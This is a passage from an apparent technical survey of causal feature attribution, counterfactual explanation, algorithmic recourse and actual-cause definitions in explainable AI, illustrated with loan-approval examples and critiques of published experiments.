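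However, the asymmetric rule is sensitive to arrows that have no causal effect. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets a value of ¼. Adding an arrow from the first feature to the second, with a causal effect of zero, changes the asymmetric values to 0 for the first and ½ for the second, while the symmetric values stay the same.

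Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, which is that a cause gets no credit for its joint effect with a feature it influences if the cause must always be added first. Their method, DAG-SHAP, assigns credit to the graph's arrows instead of its features. The arrow from training to income must be added before the arrow from income to the score, but an arrow directly from training to the score can be added at any point. A feature's value is the total credit for the arrows that leave it.

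DAG-SHAP gives the same answers as the asymmetric rule when the score is income alone, but different answers when the model combines training and income. Suppose the score is training times income. The applicant with an income of 8 then scores 24, which is 12 points above the average of 12. The asymmetric rule attributes 9 of those points to training and 3 to income, while DAG-SHAP attributes 9⅓ to training and 2⅔ to income.

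Sun and colleagues tested DAG-SHAP on one artificial dataset and two real ones, about the incomes of American adults and the wages of young men. With neural networks as the explained models, these were the average errors:

| Method | Artificial data | Adult incomes | Young men's wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
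| Causal (symmetric) | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

Much of DAG-SHAP's lead comes from how the reference values were computed. Sun and colleagues split every feature that has several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, applied the asymmetric rule to the copies and added up the results. Crediting these copies is almost the same as crediting arrows, so DAG-SHAP should match the reference apart from sampling and fitting errors. The table shows how far the other methods depart from DAG-SHAP's idea of fair credit, but it gives no reason to prefer that idea to another.

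The method also takes a lot of computation. With 100 features and 200 arrows, sampling 128 orders took 57.5 seconds on 128 parallel threads.

### Inferring the graph from data

All these methods need the user to supply a causal graph. Heskes and colleagues make this easier by asking only for a rough causal order, for example that the season comes before the weather. For features at the same level of this order, the user must also say whether they are correlated because of a common cause or because they influence each other.

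*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) infers the graph from the data instead. It uses the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables. The algorithm removes a link wherever a statistical test indicates that the pair is independent when certain other variables are held constant, then works out the direction of some of the remaining links. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each arrow by averaging over the graphs that fit the data equally well. Given only the bank's records of training and income, the PC algorithm could not determine the direction of the link. The effect of a year's training on income would be 2 in one graph and 0 in the other, so the average of 1 would be wrong whichever graph is correct.

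Causal SHAP samples the missing features according to the inferred graph. It then multiplies each feature's Shapley value by its share of the total causal effect on the outcome, and rescales the results so they add up to the gap again. The multiplication causes two problems.

Causal SHAP's formula counts causal strength twice. Suppose a model computes 2·smoking + 1.2·stress, where smoking and stress are independent and their effects on the disease are also 2 and 1.2. For a person one unit above average on both, the ordinary Shapley values are 2 and 1.2, but Causal SHAP changes them to about 2.35 and 0.85, even with a perfect graph.

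Causal SHAP also gives a value of zero to any feature with no causal path to the outcome, however the model uses that feature. Ng and colleagues prove this and treat it as an advantage. In their artificial lung cancer data, smoking and stress cause both cancer and coffee drinking, and Causal SHAP gives coffee a value of zero. But coffee would also get zero if a badly trained model based its predictions entirely on it, which is the sort of fault that people use explanations to find.

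In the reported results on artificial data, Causal SHAP came close to the reference values. It gave smoking 5.35 (reference 5.22) and stress 0.26 (reference 0.25), while SHAP with independent features gave 3.95 and 0.10. Most of the figures that Ng and colleagues label as root mean squared errors are actually sums of squared errors. The correct root mean squared errors for these two features are about 0.09 for Causal SHAP and 0.90 for SHAP, so Causal SHAP is still more accurate. However, the reference values came from running SHAP on a reduced set of features that excluded coffee, so the test assumed that coffee deserves no credit.

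Causal SHAP was evaluated on real medical data with an insertion test, which feeds features to the model in the order of importance a method assigns them and measures how quickly the predictions become accurate. It scored 0.8594 on data about irritable bowel syndrome and 0.6271 on data about colorectal cancer, while the best competing methods scored 0.8589 and 0.6263. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.02. The test also rewards features that help predict the outcome, whether or not they cause it. On the bowel data, which had 31 features, the PC algorithm took 0.26 seconds to build the graph, and calculating the Causal SHAP values took 366 seconds.

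### Causal attribution with thousands of features

Shapley-based methods become impractical with thousands of features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) builds on integrated gradients, which is much faster, and keeps its straight path from a baseline to the input. The method first fits a model that predicts each feature from its direct causes in a given graph. At each step on the path, it splits the change in a feature into the part predicted from its causes and a remainder. It credits the predicted part to the causes and the remainder to the feature itself.

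Suppose the path runs from the average customer (training 2, income 5) to the refused applicant (training 3, income 7), and the score is income. Training rises by 1 and each unit of training adds 2 to income, so the predicted part is 2, which is the whole rise in income. Training therefore gets 2 and income gets 0, as with asymmetric Shapley values.

Michiels and colleagues tested several methods against effects calculated from a known structural causal model. The reference effect of a feature was the change in the model's expected output when an intervention moved the feature from its baseline to its actual value. With 100 to 1,000 features, the new method, Causal Integrated Gradients, almost exactly reproduced the reference ranking of the features that have no causes of their own. Causal Shapley values were nearly as accurate but took hours rather than minutes to compute. Conditional SHAP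 and ordinary integrated gradients were considerably less accurate. Both causal methods used the true equations, but replacing them with equations fitted to the data made little difference to Causal Integrated Gradients.

The method also worked on simulated cells with about 2,400 genes, where causal Shapley values would have taken too long to compute. The task was to rank genes so that the regulators driving the simulation came first. The best version scored about 98, on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100. It took 29 minutes to explain between 2,500 and 3,000 cells, including 21 minutes to fit the equations.

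The last experiment used real blood cells, some of which had received interferon-β, a protein that triggers defences against viruses. No true graph exists for these data, so Michiels and colleagues built one from a database of published gene interactions. Their method ranked regulators that respond to interferon higher than two non-causal methods did, but it was worse at finding the genes whose activity interferon had changed. In B cells, interferon had changed the activity of 56 per cent of the method's top 250 genes, against 77 per cent for a version of SHAP designed for neural networks. Michiels and colleagues suggest that regulators high up the chain seldom show large changes. They describe the method as "true to the data rather than to the model" and advise against using it to debug a model.

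### When the graph is wrong

Reversing a single arrow in the causal graph can change an explanation. Suppose the bank's analyst believes that income pays for training, when in fact training raises income. If the score is income, the causal Shapley values become 0 and 2 instead of 1 and 1. If the score is training, they become 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. The bank's records fit both graphs equally well, so they would not reveal the mistake. Marginal Shapley values would not change, because they don't use a graph.

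Michiels and colleagues measured the damage on the simulated cells by corrupting the part of the graph that contains the important regulators. Their method scored 97.8 with the correct graph.

| Change to the graph | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversed arrows do the most harm. False arrows do little, probably because the fitted equations show no relationship between the two genes and give the arrow a weight near zero. If so, the result may not hold for graphs drawn by human experts. The false arrows in the experiment were random, but an expert is more likely to add one between two features that are correlated for some other reason, such as a common cause. The fitted weight would then be well above zero, and the method would pass credit along the false arrow.

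Missing variables are another source of error. The PC algorithm, as Ng and colleagues use it, assumes that no hidden variable influences the data. When Michiels and colleagues removed one of a feature's two causes from the graph in a test on artificial data, the median error in the indirect effects rose from about 29 per cent to between 74 and 79 per cent. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) reports that its techniques for a related family of Shapley values are also sensitive to mistakes in the graph, and that errors in the fitted model of the data can carry over into the values even when the graph is right.

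## Counterfactual explanations and advice on changing a decision

A counterfactual explanation shows the refused applicant what would have got the loan by describing an altered record that f would have approved. Shapley values divide a score among the features but don't show this. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have secured the loan.

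Counterfactual explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. Only the last aim requires knowledge of the world as well as of the model.

### Searching for the nearest altered record

Wachter and colleagues find the altered record x′ by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original record, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between x and x′. The weight λ controls how much reaching y′ matters. In practice, the search starts with a small λ and raises it until f(x′) is close enough to y′. It also starts from several random points because it can get stuck at a local optimum.

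The recommended distance is

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature k from its median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute changes, instead of squared ones, tends to leave most features as they were, which keeps the explanation short.

For the refused applicant, the nearest record with a score of 10 is (3, 10), because changing the training field would add distance without affecting the score.

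Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They looked for changes to these inputs that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the search set race to values such as 0.3 and −0.4, although race can only be 0 or 1 in the data. When they restricted race to those two values and used the distance they recommended, the explanations for the three white students changed only the exam score, while those for the two black students also changed their race to white.

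That is good evidence that the network used race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that doesn't change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the output.

They deliberately left out causal models. One use of a counterfactual explanation is to help people find mistakes in their records, and this doesn't require a causal model, because a typing error in the income field doesn't change the training field. They also thought it extremely difficult to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public, and they wanted to show how much was possible without one.

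### From altered records to actions

Recourse is advice to a person on what to do to obtain a different decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argued that the nearest altered record is a poor basis for such advice, because it shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there. They search instead for the cheapest set of interventions A that changes the decision:

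A* = argmin over A of cost(A; x), subject to f approving x_A

x_A = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

F stands for the structural equations, which turn noise terms into a record. F⁻¹ recovers a person's noise terms from their record, and F_A recomputes the record with the interventions in place. These are the abduction, action and prediction steps from the earlier loan calculation. Extra constraints exclude actions that nobody can take, such as getting younger.

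The refused applicant has U = 1 and so needs a training time X1 with 2·X1 + 1 ≥ 10. That means at least 4.5 years, 1.5 more than the applicant has now. Raising income by 3 in some other way would also work. If a year of training takes the applicant as much effort as raising income by one unit in another way, training takes half the effort, but someone has to choose how to compare the two.

In an example by Karimi and colleagues, a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance comes to at least $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The nearest records that would be approved have a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30 per cent of their salary, so a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval (85,000 + 5·28,000 = 225,000). Relative to each feature's range, this raise is about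 half as large a change as adding $5,000 to the balance directly.

Ignoring such effects can also make the advice fail. A model might predict a better rice yield at a higher altitude if nothing else changes, but moving up 100 metres lowers the temperature by about 1 °C, so the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing only the features that differ in the nearest altered record is guaranteed to work only if those features don't affect any others.

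They also compared how much effort each kind of advice required, using German credit data for 50 people whom a model had rated as risky. Advice based on the nearest record required on average 39 per cent more effort than causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree. For one man aged 32, the nearest record described someone six years older, while the causal advice was to wait a year and borrow $800 less.

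These reductions in effort depend on linear equations that Karimi and colleagues fitted to the data. They used the same equations to generate the advice and to test whether it worked, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would really have got a loan. Another theorem in the paper guarantees that causal advice never takes more effort than successful advice from the nearest record, so the figures only measure how much less effort it takes if the equations are right.

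Karimi and colleagues also model actions more realistically. The operation do(X = x) cuts a variable off from its usual causes, but someone who borrows from relatives to raise a bank balance can keep saving from their salary. They represent this by adding an amount to the variable and leaving its equation in place. They also distinguish features that can't change, such as race, from features that people can't set directly but can influence, such as a credit score.

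### When the equation is wrong

Suppose training adds only half as much to income as the bank believes, and the true equation is X2 = X1 + U. The applicant's record then implies U = 4. After another year and a half of training, the applicant's income is 4.5 + 4 = 8.5, and the bank refuses again.

The bank may be unable to detect this mistake from its records. People from wealthy families might train for longer and also earn more for other reasons. The records could then show income rising by 2 with each year of training, even though training itself adds only 1. An experiment that assigned training at random would expose the error.

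But even experiments can't always show what one person should do to change a decision. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that without the true causal equations, whatever the amount or kind of data, nobody can guarantee in general that a recommended action will work. The exception is an action on features that don't affect other features.

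The other applicant in the loan example, with three years of training and an income of 8, can illustrate the proof. Write the original equation as

X2 = 2·X1 + 1 + N

where N is normal noise with mean 0. This applicant has N = 1, so a fourth year of training would bring an income of 10 and the loan. Now imagine a world where the equation is the same for people with less than 3.5 years of training but becomes

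X2 = 2·X1 + 1 − N

for everyone else. In that world, people who do unusually well with little training do unusually badly with a lot. Because N is symmetric around zero, both worlds produce the same records and the same results in any randomised experiment on training. Yet in the new world the fourth year leaves this applicant's income at 9 − 1 = 8. Data on the same people before and after extra training would help, but only if nothing else about them changed in the meantime.

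Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore settle for advice that works with high probability. Their two methods both need the correct causal graph and assume that there are no hidden common causes.

One method averages over many possible equations, using a Gaussian process to assign probabilities to the curves that might have produced the data. It assumes that noise is normally distributed and is added to each effect. The method calculates a range of possible results for the applicant and accepts an action only if the average predicted chance of approval exceeds one half by a safety margin, which grows with the uncertainty of the prediction.

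The other method averages over similar people and assumes nothing about the form of the equations. It estimates what the action would do for people who share the applicant's values for every feature that the action doesn't affect. This replaces the counterfactual question about the applicant with an interventional question about the group. In the loan example, training affects income and there are no other features, so the group contains all customers. Only half of them would reach an income of 10 with 4.5 years of training, and raising that share to 90 per cent would take just over 5.1 years. Both applicants would get the same advice, although under the original equation the one who earns 8 needs only four years.

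Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the methods on simulated people, for whom they knew the true equations. The table gives the percentage of these people whose advice led to approval. Three of the simulations had three variables each. The last was a loan simulation that had seven variables and used a logistic regression as the model to be explained.

| Method | Linear equations | Non-linear equations | Noise that doesn't simply add | Loan simulation |
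|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear equation per feature | 100 | 54 | 98 | 19 |
| One flexible curve per feature | 90 | 91 | 70 | 41 |
| Average over equations | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Average over similar people | 89 | 98 | 100 | 94 |

Relying on a single fitted equation was risky, but the degree of risk depended on the model being explained. In the loan simulation, advice from the linear equations worked for only 19 per cent of people with logistic regression but for 94 per cent with a random forest. The more reliable methods recommended more demanding actions. With logistic regression, the actions were 14 per cent more demanding than under perfect knowledge when the method averaged over equations, and 50 per cent more demanding when it averaged over similar people.

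The simulations gave every method the correct graph and contained no hidden common causes. They don't show what would happen if a hidden factor such as family wealth distorted the records, or if income paid for training rather than training raising income. Averaging over equations would not correct an arrow in the graph that points the wrong way.

### LEWIS: necessity and sufficiency

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, introduced a system called LEWIS, after the philosopher David Lewis. It uses counterfactual probabilities both to rank features and to recommend actions. For a higher value x and a lower value x′ of a feature X, it calculates three scores:

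- Necessity is the probability that people with X = x whom the model approved would have been refused if X had been x′.
- Sufficiency is the probability that people with X = x′ whom the model refused would have been approved if X had been x.
- The combined score is the probability, across everyone, that the model would approve a person with X = x and refuse the same person with X = x′.

LEWIS can calculate the scores for a whole population or for a group with certain features in common. It needs a causal graph but not the equations. If the observed features are enough to adjust for every common cause of X and the decision, LEWIS can put upper and lower limits on each score. Exact values require a further assumption called monotonicity, which is that raising X never turns an approval into a refusal. When there are no common causes to adjust for, the formula for sufficiency is

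sufficiency = [P(approved | x) − P(approved | x′)] / P(refused | x′)

In the loan example, the bank approves about 15.9 per cent of people with four years of training and 0.1 per cent of people with three. The sufficiency of the fourth year is therefore about 16 per cent, which means that an extra year would get a loan for only that share of the people whom the bank refused with three. A similar formula gives a necessity of about 99 per cent, which means that nearly everyone who got a loan with four years would have been refused with three.

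To give advice, LEWIS looks for the easiest action whose sufficiency exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 90 per cent. It groups people only by features that the action doesn't affect. Training affects income, so LEWIS can't use the refused applicant's income of 7 when estimating the effect of more training. It therefore gives this person a 16 per cent chance of approval with a fourth year of training, although the earlier counterfactual calculation showed that the bank would still refuse.

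Galhotra and colleagues applied LEWIS to real data on credit, incomes, criminal defendants and drug use. Nobody knows the true scores for these data, so they checked whether the rankings agreed with earlier studies and with intuition. Such agreement is weak evidence, because a method can reproduce what people expect without being right about the model.

The tests on artificial data are more informative. On 10,000 records generated from known equations, LEWIS's scores were close to the true ones. The error stayed below 5 per cent even when raising a feature would have changed as many as a quarter of approvals to refusals, which violates monotonicity. For 1,000 people whom the model had rejected, the recommended actions always exceeded the 90 per cent threshold at the lowest possible cost. In these tests too, LEWIS was given the correct graph.

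In the same artificial data, age and sex affected the output only through account status and savings. SHAP gave age and sex scores close to zero, whereas LEWIS ranked them as influential. The two methods measure different things, as marginal and causal Shapley values do, although Galhotra and colleagues treat the result as a weakness of SHAP.

### Whether an altered record explains a decision

In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Chou, Moreira and colleagues searched three databases for work on causal and counterfactual explanation and selected 240 records. They compare 25 algorithms in a table and mark only one as causal, the recourse method by Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues. Chou and colleagues conclude that existing counterfactual methods rely on "spurious correlations rather than cause-effect relationships".

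Almost none of these methods modelled how features affect one another. But it is wrong to criticize methods like that of Wachter and colleagues for relying on spurious correlation, because, like LIME, they gather their evidence by changing the input and running f again. The criticism is fair when someone presents the altered record as advice.

Some methods in the review try to make the altered records more realistic. FACE, for example, looks for a path from the applicant to an approved record through regions that contain many real records. But a realistic record doesn't show what effect a change would have. In the bank's data, customers with an income of 10 have trained for four years on average, so (4, 10) is a more typical record than (3, 10). An applicant who followed this as advice and trained for one more year would still earn only 9.

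Adam White and Artur d'Avila Garcez argued on philosophical grounds in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) that an altered record doesn't satisfactorily explain f without a causal equation that supports the record. In the loan example, an applicant who learns that f would approve an income of 10 can't tell whether it would also approve 11, or whether the required income depends on training. The rule "approve if income is at least 10" answers both questions.

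The philosopher Sam Baron took a more favourable view in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, a 2023 reply to Chou and colleagues. Baron applied Pearl and Woodward's interventionist account and argued that ordinary counterfactual explanations can provide limited causal understanding. This seems right for claims about f, since the record (3, 10) shows that changing income alone would alter the decision. However, a single altered record does not show how the output would respond to all the other possible changes.

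### Advice that stops working when people follow it

Even correct advice can stop working if many people follow it. Suppose a bank's model favours applicants with high balances because such customers usually repay. If applicants borrow from relatives to raise their balances, they get loans without becoming more likely to repay. When the bank retrains the model on the new repayment data, a high balance counts for less, and the next applicants to follow the same advice may be refused.

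*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) examines this problem for nearest altered records, causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse, which searches for actions that would change the real outcome and not just the model's prediction of it. In the loan example, it would recommend an action that makes the applicant better able to repay. One version needs only the causal graph, but its estimates are averages, so they are less accurate for individuals.

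*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models how advice changes both people's features and the outcome a bank wants to predict. It gives conditions under which the bank can efficiently compute a policy that stays stable as people respond, and reports experiments on real and partly simulated data. The method requires a structural causal model, and the paper leaves uncertainty about the causal graph to future work.

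Other recent papers start from similar requirements. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) addresses differences in what individuals can change, and its causal version computes the effects of their actions in the same three steps as Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) also builds on structural causal models and notes that causal inference requires a way to encode assumptions about the underlying model.

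### The right to an explanation in European law

Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people do have such a right when a company makes an automated decision that significantly affects them.

The case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The credit company told her only that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it supplied also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the result the operator had received.

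The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so a convincing but unfaithful explanation would not be enough. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would also be insufficient, because people could not readily understand it. A company that considers the information a trade secret must disclose it to the competent authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

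The Court was more cautious about counterfactual explanations. It said that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. The Court thus allowed this kind of explanation without requiring it or declaring it sufficient in every case.

Such an explanation concerns the data the company used, so the company could produce it by querying its own model, without knowing how one fact about a customer affects another. The Court said the main purpose of the right is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, and it did not require companies to advise people on how to get a better one. If a score depended on a customer's date of birth or sex, the explanation could give her grounds for a challenge without showing her how to improve the score.

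## Explanations built on formal definitions of actual cause

A counterfactual explanation shows a loan applicant one way to get a different decision, but not necessarily which facts produced the bank's decision. Philosophers call such facts actual causes. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general causal claim, whereas "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer" names an actual cause.

Lawyers often test causal claims by asking whether the outcome would have happened but for the supposed cause. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. Either one would have secured the loan without the other, so the but-for test implies that neither caused the approval. The same problem often arises with image classifiers, because a cat's face and its tail may each be enough for the label "cat".

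### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed applying the but-for test while holding some other variables fixed. Their definition has three versions, from 2001, 2005 and 2015. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, introduced the last of these, and "the 2015 definition" below refers to it. Some facts X = x are an actual cause of an outcome if they meet three conditions:

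1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that changing X to some other value while holding W at its actual values would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

The set W is called the witness. In the approval example, changing A alone has no effect, whether or not we hold B at its actual value. Changing A and B together turns the approval into a refusal. The pair is therefore the actual cause, and the income and the guarantor are each part of a cause.

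The 2001 and 2005 versions also allow W to take values it did not have. If we suppose there was no guarantor, the approval depends on the income, so the income is a cause by itself. By the same reasoning, so is the guarantor. But allowing such values can give odd results. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. The earlier versions count the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival, because survival would have depended on it if the coffee had been poisoned. Under the 2015 definition, the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison.

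Witnesses are most useful when one cause prevents another from acting. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary bank that refuses all women and checks credit only for men. It refuses Alice, who has bad credit. If we consider only inputs and outputs, the bank refuses anyone who is female or has bad credit, so Alice's gender and credit form a joint cause, like the income and the guarantor.

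We can now add a variable for whether the applicant failed a credit check. Alice did not fail the check, because the bank never ran it. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender to male, the bank approves the loan, so her gender is a cause by itself. Her credit is not a cause under any choice of witness.

This answer requires knowing the steps inside the bank. A second bank might check everyone's credit first and then refuse the women who pass. It would return the same decision as the first bank for every applicant, so nobody could tell the two apart by querying them, but the cause of Alice's refusal would be her credit. SHAP splits the responsibility roughly evenly between gender and credit because the two features play the same role in the bank's input-output behaviour. Urbaniak and colleagues attribute the split to its reliance on correlation, but gender and credit are independent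 in their example.

Halpern accepts that adding variables can turn part of a cause into a cause and regards this as an advantage of the 2015 definition. He also writes that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one.

### Degree of responsibility

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to grade causes. A fact's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on that fact. In the approval example k is 1, so the income and the guarantor each have a responsibility of ½. If the bank accepted any one of five conditions and the applicant met them all, each condition would have a responsibility of ⅕. If the bank required both an income and a guarantor, each would have a responsibility of 1.

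Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, give the formula that goes with the 2015 definition:

responsibility = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

The newer formula uses the cause and witness with the smallest combined size. For the approval, X is the pair and W is empty, so the score is again ½. For Alice's gender, the older formula gives 1 because no other variable has to change from its actual value, while the newer one gives ½ because it also counts the variable held fixed. Readers therefore need to know which definition a responsibility score comes from to interpret it.

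### Beckers's definitions

In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) argues that an explanation meant to guide action must be causal and needs a causal model of the world as well as f, because acting on one feature can change others. For example, suppose everyone with savings above $1 million rents a safe-deposit box and qualifies for a loan. A model could correctly predict approval from the box, but renting one would not get anyone a loan.

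Beckers's main example adapts the earlier recourse case, with its threshold of $225,000 for salary plus five times savings, by adding an initial deposit to the 30 per cent of salary that people save. An applicant with a salary of $50,000 and a deposit of $25,000 has savings of $40,000 and gets the loan. Beckers distinguishes three ways in which facts can guarantee an outcome:

- Weak sufficiency means that they guarantee it if nobody interferes with any other variable.
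- Direct sufficiency means that they guarantee it whatever values the other variables take.
- Strong sufficiency along a set N means that they guarantee it whatever happens to the other variables, as long as nobody interferes with those in N.

The salary and deposit are only weakly sufficient in this example. If the applicant is told that these guarantee the loan and then spends $20,000 of the savings, the bank will refuse the loan. A sufficient explanation, as Beckers defines it, therefore states both the facts and the set N. Here it would be "Your salary and deposit guarantee the loan as long as you leave your savings alone."

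A counterfactual explanation adds an alternative value that would guarantee a different outcome under the same conditions. In the original recourse case, the explanation for the refusal is that the applicant's salary was $75,000 rather than $85,000, with the deposit held at $2,500 and the savings allowed to rise with the salary.

Beckers defines an actual cause as a part of a minimal sufficient explanation that would not work equally well or better if that part took its alternative value. In the approval example, a high income guarantees approval by itself and a low income does not, so the high income is an actual cause. The guarantor is an actual cause for the same reason. In this example, the definition agrees with the older Halpern-Pearl versions but not with the 2015 one.

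Beckers also proves that if no input affects another, the three kinds of sufficiency coincide, as do the different kinds of counterfactual dependence. The distinctions therefore matter for advice but not for questions about f alone. The paper assumes complete knowledge of a deterministic causal model and reports no experiments.

### Why exact answers take too long

Images suit these definitions because their pixels can be edited independently. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, treat a classifier as a causal model in which the pixels determine the label and do not affect one another. Halpern's definition of an explanation requires the chosen pixels to be sufficient for the label and at least one of them to belong to an actual cause. Chockler and Halpern prove that, in this model, any minimal sufficient set also meets the second requirement if some other image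 would get a different label.

Even so, finding a minimal set is hard. One query can check that a set of 40 pixels produces the label "cat", but checking that no smaller selection of them does can take about a trillion queries. There are 2⁴⁰ selections, and a network may label a small one "cat" even when it doesn't give that label to a larger one containing it. Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of pixels is an explanation is co-NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time on some cases.

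Deciding whether something is an actual cause under the 2015 definition is harder still when variables can affect one another, because the search must also cover possible witnesses. The general problem is complete for DP, a class of problems that combine an NP condition with a co-NP condition. Even when the candidate cause is a single fact, the problem is NP-complete.

### ReX: responsibility by covering parts of an image

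ReX, the tool that Chockler and colleagues built, avoids the exhaustive search by working with rectangles first.

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Cover every combination of them and record which of the altered images keep the original label.
3. Give each rectangle a responsibility of 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient combination that contains it. If the network needs both left-hand rectangles, each gets ½.
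4. Divide the important rectangles again in the same way, keeping any others they depend on visible. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four have equal responsibility.
5. Repeat from 20 random starting divisions and average the results into a score for each pixel.
6. Starting from a fully covered image, uncover pixels in order of their score until the network returns the original label. The uncovered pixels are the explanation.

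The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The resulting set is sufficient, because ReX checks it on f, but it may contain unnecessary pixels. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, ReX found that the rear tyre alone was enough for the label "bus".

The method depends on pixels being causally independent. Chockler and colleagues defend this on the grounds that covering part of a photograph doesn't change the rest. Chockler and Halpern are more cautious, and call for methods that can handle causal links between pixels, such as one pixel switching another off. Such a link would matter when asking how a device produces an image, but not when editing the finished file, so independence seems a safe assumption for questions about f.

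ReX also assumes that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible rectangles, an assumption that could fail for images designed to fool a classifier. Its explanations depend on what replaces the covered pixels, and the partly covered images are as unnatural as LIME's samples.

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with up to eight other tools on three networks and four image collections. They applied the last step of ReX to every tool's pixel ranking. The table shows the average percentage of an ImageNet photograph needed to recover the label. Grad-CAM uses gradients from inside the network, RISE covers random patches, and KernelSHAP is the general-purpose version of SHAP.

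| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

ReX gave the smallest explanations in all twelve combinations of network and image collection, and took about six seconds per image. But ReX is designed to find small sufficient sets, and the other tools are not. The tools were also compared on an insertion test like the one for Causal SHAP, but scored by the network's confidence. ReX did best on all four image collections with ResNet50, but LIME beat ReX on all four with ViT.

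A more independent test used photographs with black patches that did not change the label. With ResNet50, an average of 97 per cent of ReX's explanation lay outside the patches, compared with 85 to 92 per cent for the other tools. None of these tests compares the responsibility scores with exact values, which would take too long to compute for a full-sized image.

Ranking pixels by importance also fails to explain some labels. A tumour can appear anywhere in a brain scan, so every pixel is equally important for the label "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern argue that their definition covers such cases, for example by requiring an explanation to include pixels from all the places where a tumour is most likely, but they say that no existing tool can produce these explanations.

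### Sampling witnesses instead of searching for them

In September 2026 Urbaniak and colleagues introduced probabilistic causal impact, a method that estimates a graded score for each variable in a causal model that may include chance. Each round of sampling has three steps:

1. Draw the model's noise, a set of suspected causes that includes the variable, and a set of witnesses to hold at their actual values.
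2. Run the model twice with the same noise, once with the suspects at their actual values and once with alternative values.
3. Score the pair of outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score can be 1 if the first run reproduces what happened and the second does not, and 0 otherwise.

A variable's final score is an average over many rounds, scaled by how often the variable is among the suspects. Halpern's definition requires at least one witness set that reveals a dependence, whereas this method measures how often randomly drawn sets reveal one.

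Urbaniak and colleagues tried it on a version of Alice's bank that checks 20 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, and occasionally overrides the result. Alice's gender scored 0.263 and her credit 0.199. Without witnesses, gender scored 0.210 and credit 0.240, which is the wrong order.

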